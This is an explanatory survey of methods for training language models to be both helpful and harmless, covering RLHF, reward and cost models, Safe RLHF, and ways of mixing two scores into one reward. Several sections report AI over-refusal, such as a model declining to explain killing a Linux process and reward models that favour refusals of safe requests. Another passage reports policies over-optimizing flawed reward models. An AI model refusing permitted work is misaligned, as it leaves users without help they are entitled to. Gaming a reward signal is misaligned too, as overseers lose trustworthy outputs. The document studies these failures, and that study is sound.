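# Constrained and multi-objective training of language models for helpfulness and harmlessness

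## Why do helpfulness and harmlessness pull against each other in training?

A language model is a neural network that is first trained on a huge body of documents to predict how a piece of text continues. After this training, it may continue a question instead of answering it, and it can produce insults or dangerous instructions if the documents contained them. Developers therefore train it further before they release it. Two aims of this further training are helpfulness, which is how well a response serves what the user asked for, and harmlessness, which is how far a response avoids content or assistance that could cause harm. People, or a scorer trained on people's judgments, judge responses on both. The two aims do not conflict on ordinary requests, such as for a summary or a recipe, but they do on some others, where improving one tends to reduce the other.

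Developers usually train models to be helpful and harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which turns people's choices between responses into a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of a longer process. Developers also train the model to imitate example answers, and they run reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Helpfulness and harmlessness can't be checked this way, so the training signal has to come from people's preferences.

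### From comparisons to a trained policy

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, called the reference model and written π_ref. The probability that it produces response y to prompt x is π_ref(y|x). The model being trained, called the policy and written π, starts as a copy of the reference model.

The developer first samples two responses to each of many prompts, and people pick the better response in each pair. Picking is often easier than writing a good answer from scratch, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. To turn the picks into scores, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. Each response has a hidden score r(x,y), and the chance that a person picks y₁ over y₂ is

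P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. A Bradley-Terry score therefore has no natural zero, unlike the output of a cost model, a network trained to score harmfulness with zero as the line between safe and unsafe.

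The network that estimates r is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimizes, on average over all comparisons,

loss = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

with y_c the response people chose and y_r the one they rejected. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts it 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and training shifts the scores accordingly.

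Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (often proximal policy optimization, PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The quantity to maximize is

E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses, and the second is the KL penalty. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two models have identical distributions and large when the policy often gives responses that the reference model would almost never give. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

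*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that without a KL penalty, the best possible policy puts all its probability on whichever response scores highest. This would happen even with a perfect reward model. Real reward models are far from perfect and are most reliable on responses like those in their training data, so a policy that drifts away from such responses can score highly with bad text. Lambert calls this over-optimization and reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

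### The ideal result in closed form

The penalized objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. Divide the objective by −β, so that maximizing becomes minimizing. What remains is the average of

log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x,y)/β

This is the logarithm of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). That product is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that its values need not add up to one. Dividing it by their sum, Z(x), repairs this. The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between the policy and the repaired distribution, minus log Z(x), which the policy cannot influence. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

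π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

or, leaving out the normalizing sum, π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β).

The probability that the ideal policy gives response y to prompt x, written π*(y|x), equals the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward r(x,y). A smaller β gives the reward more influence. Suppose the reference model answers a certain request 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the refusal 2 points higher. The ideal policy then refuses 23% of the time with β = 2, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5.

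Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, where the reference model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β sets how much reward is needed to justify a given departure from the prior. A response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that adding a constant to the reward of every response to the same prompt leaves π* unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z(x).

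Taking logarithms and solving the formula for the reward gives r(x,y) = β·log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x). In a Bradley-Terry comparison the Z(x) terms cancel, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), targets the same ideal policy. DPO and reinforcement learning both only approximate π*, because networks have limited flexibility and training ends at some point.

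### A harmful request and an innocent one

The formula leaves open what r measures, and different measures can favor different responses. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives a full, well-organized answer, and the other declines and mentions the legal risks. A reward for helpfulness alone raises the probability of the full answer, since it does more of what the user asked, while a reward for harmlessness alone raises the probability of the refusal. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so someone has to decide which reward counts for more.

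Models sometimes refuse innocent requests. In 2023, a common test of chat models was the question "i want to know how to kill linux process", which is about stopping a program on a computer. Lambert reproduces a reply that declines to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". This refusal reduces helpfulness without improving harmlessness, because answering the question endangers nobody. Refusing requests that could be answered safely is called over-refusal. Lambert cautions against blaming the training method alone, since system prompts (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation) and the choice of training data also contributed. Lambert also reports that such refusals have become less prominent.

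Reward models trained only on harmlessness data can learn to favor refusals almost regardless of the request. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) tested such models on XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe prompts with safe ones that sound dangerous. The models scored the refusal higher 98.7% of the time when refusing was right, but scored the answer higher only 5.8% of the time when answering was right.

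### Anthropic's 2022 experiments

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the first detailed measurements in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two separate sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke bad behavior ("red-teaming") and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers largely let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

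They then trained reward models on mixtures of the two sets, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would get about half of the harmlessness comparisons right, so a score well below half means that training on helpfulness alone had taught the model to tend to prefer the more harmful response. Training on both sets largely solved this, and the resulting reward models did well on both.

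Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of data and less sensitive to the mixture. The team trained seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). In a related test, they kept all the data but raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and by 1.5% in the largest. They tentatively suggest that a reward model trained on both sets first sorts requests into reasonable and harmful ones, then scores each group by its own standard, and that larger networks sort better.

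Training a model on two skills at once does not always create this kind of conflict. When Bai and colleagues added comparisons of text summaries to the training data, their large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. The conflict therefore has something to do with helpfulness and harmlessness in particular.

The conflict also showed up in the trained policies. Policies trained only for helpfulness were much easier to provoke into harmful replies. Those trained for both goals were far less harmful and still very helpful, although people who judged helpfulness alone preferred the helpfulness-only policies. Early in the project, many policies trained for both gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much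 for harmlessness and not enough for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" earns a very good harmlessness score and is much easier to learn than giving useful help.

The KL penalty did little to prevent this. The team set β to 0.001, and the KL divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100, so the penalty usually reduced the reward by less than 0.1. They thought it might be unnecessary. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning did help.

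Some of the conflict Bai and colleagues measured came from how they had gathered the data. Red-teamers always picked the worse reply, so the models learned what to avoid but saw few examples of a good reply to a bad request, such as one that explains the objection and tries to talk the user out of it. Bai and colleagues still expected a real conflict, in which added caution would somewhat reduce performance. Their evidence that the conflict shrinks as models get larger comes from the reward models, and they did not show the same for the policies.

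More recent work finds the same conflict in the same data. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, some on helpfulness, some on harmlessness and some on both, using two families of small open models. The models trained on both often did worse than the single-objective models. Of the test items that at least one single-objective model got right, the models trained on both also got right 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. This measure is demanding because it counts every item that either single-objective model got right, even by chance. The 2022 results also suggest that interference would be greatest in small models like these.

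### The Pareto front

When each model has two scores, it is not always clear which model is better. As an example, four imaginary models are each scored from 0 to 100 on helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 75 | 70 |
| Model 3 | 50 | 90 |
| Model 4 | 60 | 60 |

There is no reason to use Model 4, because Model 2 dominates it, meaning that Model 2 is better on both objectives. Dominance doesn't settle the choice among Models 1, 2 and 3, because every gain on one objective comes with a loss on the other. If these four were the only achievable models, Models 1, 2 and 3 would form the Pareto front, the set of achievable models that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on the other.

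A developer who swaps Model 1 for Model 3 moves along the front, giving up helpfulness for harmlessness. Training a model that scores 75 and 85 would move the front itself, because that model would be more harmless than Model 2 and no less helpful. Something similar happened later in 2022, when Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model's judgments based on a short list of written principles. They attributed the earlier assistant's evasive replies to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasion. In new comparisons, crowdworkers judged the policies trained with the new method less harmful than the older ones at the same level of helpfulness. These crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which suited a method designed to avoid evasion.

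Even with the best available data and methods, a developer has to choose a point on the Pareto front and find a training procedure that reaches it. The developer can add the two scores with fixed weights, maximize helpfulness under a limit on harm, or train separate models and blend them. How to set the balance and whether these procedures can reach different balances are partly mathematical and partly experimental questions.

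Joint training may couple helpfulness and harmlessness within the network, so that later training or intervention cannot change one without changing the other, or it may leave them separable, so that each can still be changed on its own. Helpfulness and harmlessness scores alone cannot show which has happened, because a coupled model and a separable one can have the same scores.

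## Should one model or two score the responses?

A developer can train one reward model on comparisons that cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, or train separate models to score helpfulness and harm. Bai and colleagues' large reward models did well on both kinds of data at once, so a single model can learn both standards if it is big enough. The reasons for using two models have more to do with what annotators must decide when they label the data and what the developer can still change afterwards.

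When a user asks how to become a serial killer, an annotator who must pick the better of two responses has to weigh completeness against danger. Two annotators can agree on how complete and how dangerous each response is and still choose differently, because they weigh those qualities differently. Their choices also fix the balance in the data, so a developer who later wants a more cautious model needs new labels. With separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the developer can change a weight or a limit instead.

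### Two rankings for each pair

Dai and colleagues at Peking University built Safe RLHF around this separation. Their annotators first check each response against 14 categories of harm and label it safe or unsafe. The categories range from narrow ones, such as animal abuse and self-harm, to broad ones, such as controversial topics and nonviolent unethical behavior. A response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category, so both responses in a pair can be safe, or both unsafe.

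The annotators then rank two responses to the same prompt twice, independently, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness, which means clarity, relevance and quality. In the serial killer example, the two rankings differ, and the annotators label only the refusal "safe". Anthropic's 2022 data also separated helpfulness from harmlessness, but the comparisons for each came from different conversations. In Safe RLHF, every pair has both rankings, so the data show where the two aims agree and where they conflict.

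In early consultations, the team learned that crowdworkers could find the artificially separated criteria hard to understand, so it wrote two guides for them. It also kept only the 70 of about 200 candidates whose answers on a test matched the researchers' at least 90% of the time.

### A cost with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model C(x,y), whose output is higher for more harmful responses. Let y_m be the response that annotators ranked as more harmful and y_l the less harmful one. The first part of the cost model's loss is the usual Bradley-Terry term:

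−log σ(C(x,y_m) − C(x,y_l))

Like any Bradley-Terry loss, this term doesn't fix where zero falls on the scale, so the zero point can differ from prompt to prompt. A cost model could give 4 and 6 to two harmless cake recipes and −6 and −4 to two sets of bomb instructions, and the pairwise loss would be the same as if the recipes had scored −6 and −4 and the instructions 4 and 6.

Giving each prompt its own arbitrary zero does not change the ideal policy under a reward model, but it would undermine a limit on harm. Safe RLHF trains the policy to maximize reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, and it raises the weight on the cost while the policy exceeds that limit. If the zero varied arbitrarily between prompts, the average cost would not show whether the responses were safe, so the weight would rise and fall for no good reason.

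The safety labels provide the missing reference point. Let s be +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The second part of the loss is

−log σ(s_m·C(x,y_m)) − log σ(s_l·C(x,y_l))

These classification terms shrink as a cost moves further onto the correct side of zero and grow as it moves onto the wrong side.

The two parts look different, but they fit a single Bradley-Terry model. Dai and colleagues imagine a response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. An unsafe response is more harmful than y₀, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives this outcome the probability

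σ(C(x,y) − C(x,y₀)) = σ(C(x,y))

The probability that a safe response is less harmful than y₀ is σ(0 − C(x,y)) = σ(−C(x,y)). Both expressions equal σ(s·C(x,y)), the quantity inside the classification terms. Each safety label therefore works as an additional comparison between a real response and y₀, the imaginary borderline response. Nobody has to write y₀, because training requires only its cost, which is zero by definition, and the outcome of the comparison, which the label supplies. Because the borderline cost is zero for every prompt, costs can be compared across prompts.

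Over three rounds of data collection and training, the cost models gave 85% to 96% of test responses a score with the correct sign and ordered 74% to 76% of the pairs correctly.

### Evidence for separate labels

Annotators were more consistent when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The 90% figure partly reflects quality control, because batches of labels had to reach 90% approval to be accepted. Higher agreement suggests that the separate questions are clearer, but the developer must now decide how much danger to accept in exchange for more help.

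To test whether separate labels also produce better policies, the team had annotators relabel the first-round responses with one overall preference per pair. It then used these labels to train Alpaca-7B, a small open chat model, with standard RLHF. In evaluations by OpenAI's GPT-4, the new policy was notably more helpful than the original Alpaca-7B, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

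This ablation changes both the labels and the training algorithm, so either could explain the result. The single-preference policy was trained with one fixed reward instead of a reward and an adjustable limit on cost. The separate labels also contain more information, since each pair has two rankings and two safety labels instead of one ranking. A cleaner test of the labels would train both policies with the same algorithm, using a fixed weighted sum of reward and cost for the policy with separate labels. Dai and colleagues did train policies on such sums, but they compared them with the full Safe RLHF method to test the algorithm, not the labels.

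*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up by the same group, has the same problem. The group collected 166,800 preference annotations, with overall and separate preferences for the same pairs, and extended the scheme to 19 harm categories and three severity levels. They trained three Alpaca models on each kind of preference, again using standard RLHF for the overall preferences and Safe RLHF for the separate ones. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the same model before training.

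| Starting model | Helpfulness, overall labels | Helpfulness, separate labels | Harmlessness, overall labels | Harmlessness, separate labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | 81.4 | 87.3 | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| Alpaca 2 | 84.3 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 94.0 |
| Alpaca 3 | 82.5 | 87.8 | 86.8 | 92.5 |

The combination of separate labels and Safe RLHF won every time, though its lead in harmlessness on the first model was only 0.4 points. In the 2023 ablation, however, the single-preference policy fell furthest behind on harmlessness. The combination's advantage is fairly consistent, but neither study shows how much of it comes from the labels.

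### Separate scorers in larger systems

Meta also trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The developers expected a single model to struggle because it would have to pick the better response and distinguish innocent prompts from ones designed to provoke harm. Collecting the comparisons separately also let them give annotators specific instructions for each aim.

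Each of Meta's two reward models did best on its own kind of data. On helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was much smaller on safety comparisons, where the helpfulness model was right 62.8% of the time and the safety model 64.5%. Both models were specialized, so these results do not show that one model trained equally on both aims would have done worse. Tanwar and Atanasova's small reward models trained on both aims often did perform worse, but Bai and colleagues' large ones did not.

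Meta's results support the classification term. When Meta added a similar term to the loss of its safety model, the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, while its accuracy on comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. A scorer evidently learns different things from labels and comparisons, and a model can be fairly good at ordering responses while its threshold is in the wrong place.

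Later systems keep the scorers apart in other ways. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a large reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of compared responses, and its safety model on 106,000 responses individually labeled "safe" or "unsafe". The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well. Each general query belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the response. On safety queries, the safety score therefore did not favor a useful safe reply over a bare refusal.

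The two scorers can also differ in size. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a helpfulness model built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a safety model built on the 8-billion-parameter version. Both learned from pairs of responses, and for the safety model, experts compared the responses for safety violations.

### Is a classifier a better cost model?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, accept that harm needs its own scorer but object to training that scorer on comparisons. Suppose annotators label two responses safe but rank one as slightly more harmful. The pairwise term in the loss pushes that response's cost up, while the classification term pushes it down. If the pairwise term outweighs the classification term, the safe response ends up with a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe.

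Their argument turns on counting. K responses to a prompt have K safety labels but K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the comparisons outnumber the labels as K grows. In their worked example, the safer response has a fixed cost of −0.9 and the other has a cost of C, which should minimize

−N·log σ(C + 0.9) − K·log σ(−C)

where N is the number of comparisons. Setting the derivative to zero gives N/K = σ(C)·(1 + e^(C+0.9)). At C = 0.1, the right side is about 2, which is the ratio of comparisons to labels when there are five responses. Five responses are then enough to give a safe one a positive cost.

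The example differs slightly from Safe RLHF's loss, in which Dai and colleagues apply the classification term to both responses in every pair, so a response that appears in four pairs has its label counted four times. If the other four responses all have a cost of −0.9, the more harmful one then has as many label terms as comparisons, and its best cost is −0.45, which is safe. Training can also lower the cost of the safer response, which the example holds fixed. Costs of −6 for the safer response and −3 for the more harmful one put both on the safe side and in the right order. Even with Pandit and colleagues' own counts, these costs reduce the loss to about a tenth of its value at −0.9 and 0.1. The two terms need not conflict, though they may in practice if the labels are noisy or the network cannot separate the responses well enough.

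Pandit and colleagues report that Safe RLHF's cost model makes this mistake. They compared it with their own classifier, which outputs a probability of harm. They made the classifier by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. These include harmless answers with alarming words, because the team had noticed that Safe RLHF's cost model seemed to react to such words. For example, the cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that told a novelist to call a locksmith.

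Both scorers scored 1,000 replies from the Safe RLHF policy. The classifier passed 786 as safe, and human reviewers confirmed 714 of them. The cost model passed only 94, and reviewers confirmed 86. Reviewers agreed with about 91% of each scorer's passes, but the cost model rejected at least 628 replies that they considered safe.

In another test, the team trained its classifier on Safe RLHF's training data and ran both scorers on the same 1,000 test responses. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. The classifier flagged 526 of the unsafe responses and 22 of the safe ones. This is the strongest evidence for the objection, because both scorers were trained on the same data. However, they started from different networks, and the classifier's had already been through Meta's safety training.

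The cost model's result amounts to an accuracy of 58%, which is also hard to reconcile with the 85% to 96% that Dai and colleagues measured. The gap could come from a different model version, prompt format or threshold, or from a weakness that only some test data expose. Ji and colleagues found that a score of zero from their own cost model matched the point at which human raters began to call responses safe. They describe its loss as a pairwise loss with classification terms added, but the formula they print has only the classification terms, so it is unclear how far this result supports the combined loss.

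Pandit and colleagues also tested whether a better cost model leads to a better policy. They kept Safe RLHF's training algorithm, replaced its cost model with their classifier, and had people judge the resulting policy on prompts from their own evaluation set. The share of safe responses rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. With their own training method, which uses a fixed penalty for breaking the limit, the same replacement raised the share of safe responses from 70.3% to 93.6%.

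Dai and colleagues had tried a similar replacement in 2023 and found the opposite. When they used a safety classifier's output as the cost, harmlessness improved much less than with their combined cost model. This may be because a classifier learns to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, but its training does little to make it rank responses within each group. A policy that gives mostly unsafe answers early in training then gets little guidance about which of them are less bad. Converting the output to a probability makes this worse, because raw scores of 4 and 8 become 0.982 and 0.9997, which are almost the same reward. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their binary labels leave out degrees of harm.

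Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, make the same criticism of safety classifiers and keep both kinds of training. Their model takes a written set of safety rules as input along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. They train it to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and also train it on pairs in which the conversation stays the same but one version of the rules is stricter. Without these pairs, its scores matched the frequency of violations less well. Policies trained with the full model had a better balance of helpfulness and safety than the baselines. Because the pairs compare rules instead of responses, this method never has to rank one safe response as more harmful than another, the step Pandit and colleagues object to.

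## How can two scores be mixed into a single reward?

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each response, so a developer with separate scores for helpfulness and harm must combine them before training the policy. The developer can add the scores with fixed weights, use one score for some responses and the other for the rest, or multiply the two. These rules can rank the same responses differently.

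Suppose a user asks how thieves steal cars, and the policy produces three responses: step-by-step instructions, a general overview of well-known methods with advice on protecting a car, and a bare refusal. Two scorers rate each response from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness and the other for safety, where 1 means fully safe. The table gives the reward under each rule.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Sum, equal weights | Sum, 80% on helpfulness | Switch, untagged prompt | Switch, tagged prompt | Product |
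|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Overview | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum is w·h + (1 − w)·s, where h is helpfulness, s is safety and w is the weight on helpfulness. With equal weights, the overview gets the highest reward. The instructions get the highest reward when w is above 0.75, and the refusal does when w is below about 0.17. Enough extra helpfulness can always make up for a loss of safety, at the same rate for every prompt.

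The switch comes from *Llama 2* (2023). Meta tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. If the prompt about car theft is untagged, the instructions get their safety score of 0 and the other responses get their helpfulness scores, so the overview gets the highest reward. If the prompt is tagged, every response gets its safety score, so the refusal gets the highest reward.

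On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe responses. On untagged prompts, the other 45% would receive their helpfulness scores as rewards. If the safety scorer gave the car theft instructions 0.20 instead of 0, their reward on an untagged prompt would rise from 0 to 0.90, the highest of the three. A higher threshold would catch more unsafe responses but also flag more safe ones.

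The switch also means that scores from different models are compared. On the untagged prompt, the instructions' reward comes from the safety model and the refusal's from the helpfulness model, and 0.10 may not mean the same thing on both scales. Meta rescaled the selected scores, which made training more stable and kept the reward in proportion to the KL penalty, but this doesn't put the two models on a common scale. DeepSeek-R1's training avoided the problem because the prompt alone determined which model scored the responses.

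The product, h·s, gives the instructions a reward of 0. If their safety score were 0.20, their reward would be 0.18, which is more than the bare refusal gets but much less than the overview gets. A small error in the safety score therefore changes the product only slightly, but it can completely change the switched reward.

### Choosing fixed weights

A weighted sum has a simple effect on the ideal policy. If the weights are w_h and w_s, putting the sum into the formula for π* gives

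π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(w_h·h(x,y)/β) · exp(w_s·s(x,y)/β)

Each score multiplies the reference model's probability of a response by its own factor. Only the ratios of the helpfulness and safety weights to the KL coefficient, w_h/β and w_s/β, matter, so doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β. Raising only the safety weight makes the policy more cautious and also lets it move further from the reference model.

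The formula does not specify which weights to use, and researchers often set them by hand. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a model that reads text and images and can ask clarifying questions before it answers. Its reward adds terms for safety, helpfulness and short conversations, and subtracts a penalty for refusing harmless requests. When the safety weight and the over-refusal penalty were about equal in early experiments, the model alternated between refusing too much and giving unsafe answers. The researchers then made the safety weight much larger.

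The weights can also depend on the prompt. In *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026), a safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. A response to a sensitive prompt that the model ought to answer earns 0.5 points for being safe and 1.0 for complying. The maximum is therefore the same for both prompts, but refusing the sensitive one earns only 0.5 points.

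Adding a negative helpfulness score may also take away the reward that a safe but mediocre response earned for safety. *AlphaAlign* (2025) guards against this by giving extra reward to more helpful responses and never subtracting reward for low quality.

It is hard to judge weighted sums in general when the weights are set by hand, because a bad result may come from a poorly chosen weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights when they compared weighted sums with their constrained method.

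### Scores on different scales

Weights mean little unless the scores have similar scales. Suppose the helpfulness model in the car theft example gives scores ten times as large, so the responses get 9, 6 and 1 instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, while the safety scores stay the same. If the developer adds the two scores, the totals are 9.0 for the instructions, 6.9 for the overview and 2.0 for the refusal. The instructions now have the highest total, although the responses haven't changed.

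Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that response.

Normalizing the total in this way does not correct the mismatch, because the larger score already dominates the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) instead normalizes each reward within the group before adding them. It then rescales the results across the whole training batch, which keeps them from growing as the developer adds rewards. The next table applies both methods to the mismatched scores, without the batch step.

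| Response | Total | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage when each score is normalized first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 9.0 | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| Overview | 6.9 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Bare refusal | 2.0 | −1.10 | −0.41 |

Under GRPO, training makes the instructions more likely. With separate normalization, it makes only the overview more likely.

Liu and colleagues focused mainly on another problem, which arises even when the scales match. Suppose two responses are scored on two yes-or-no rewards, and one response earns neither. Under GRPO, the other response gets an advantage of 0.71 whether it earns one reward or both. If each reward is normalized separately, it gets 0.71 for one and 1.41 for both, so meeting both aims produces a stronger training signal.

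But separate normalization can't resolve a direct conflict between the two scores. Suppose two of three responses are helpful but unsafe, and the third is safe but unhelpful. Their helpfulness rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and their safety rewards are 0, 0 and 1. With equal weights, the normalized rewards are exact opposites (0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for helpfulness, and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for safety), so they cancel and training favors none of the responses, although Liu and colleagues cite this pattern as one where their method gives non-zero advantages.

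The experiments covered tool use, mathematics and programming, not safety. In the tool-use task, the model had to call the right software functions and use the right output format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% with GRPO to 32.8% with separate normalization, and correct formatting rose from 76.3% to 80.7%.

In the mathematics experiments, the model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under a length limit, which was much easier. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. On a set of competition problems, accuracy under their method rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of responses over the limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

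Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that refusing is easier to learn than giving useful help, so reducing the safety weight slightly may do little to stop over-refusal. Multiplying the two scores works somewhat like Liu and colleagues' conditional reward, because a safe response gets little reward unless it is also helpful.

Normalization can give a score full influence even when its weight is tiny. Suppose all the responses in a group are equally helpful, but half are safe and half are not, and the safety weight is 0.01. The totals differ by only 0.01, but GRPO divides them by a standard deviation that has shrunk by the same factor, so the advantages are the same as with a weight of 1. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports this effect in models trained to act as agents. In groups where every attempt at the task failed, a small extra reward for predictions dominated the training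 signal. Training collapsed at every coefficient tried across a tenfold range.

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) addresses how a large-scale reward affects the size of the advantages. In its example of four responses and three rewards, the variance of one reward makes up 91.1% of the quantity that determines the divisor for the advantages. The method replaces this quantity with one based on the correlations between rewards, which do not depend on scale. The paper reports a better balance between usefulness and security in agents that must do a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions. But every response in a group has the same divisor, so the method changes the size of the updates but not the ranking of the responses, and a reward that dominates the sum still determines that ranking.

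The choice of mixing rule hardly mattered in the one direct test on helpfulness and safety. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) compared a sum, a product and separate normalization for training a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average of the model's helpfulness and harmlessness scores under each rule on three sets of prompts.

| Rule | Alpaca | Anthropic's comparisons | PKU-SafeRLHF |
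|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.26 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| Product | 3.25 | 3.53 | 5.57 |
| Separate normalization | 3.20 | 3.53 | 5.56 |

The training prompts came from Alpaca, which consists largely of ordinary instructions. Few of them would put helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict, so they were a weak test of rules that differ mainly when the two conflict.

### OpenAI's safe-completions

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a reward at a large developer that multiplies the two scores. OpenAI had trained earlier models to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer it fully or refuse. This made their behavior depend heavily on wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when a user asked about igniting a material used in fireworks, but refused when the user asked for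 the same information in slightly more suspicious wording.

Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the apparent intent of the request. It starts with example responses of three types: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully follows OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and somewhere in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score is multiplied by s, so a response with s = 0 gets no reward however helpful it is. At s = 0.5, a gain in helpfulness raises the reward half as much as it would in a fully safe response. In a weighted sum, by contrast, the same gain adds the same amount at every level of safety.

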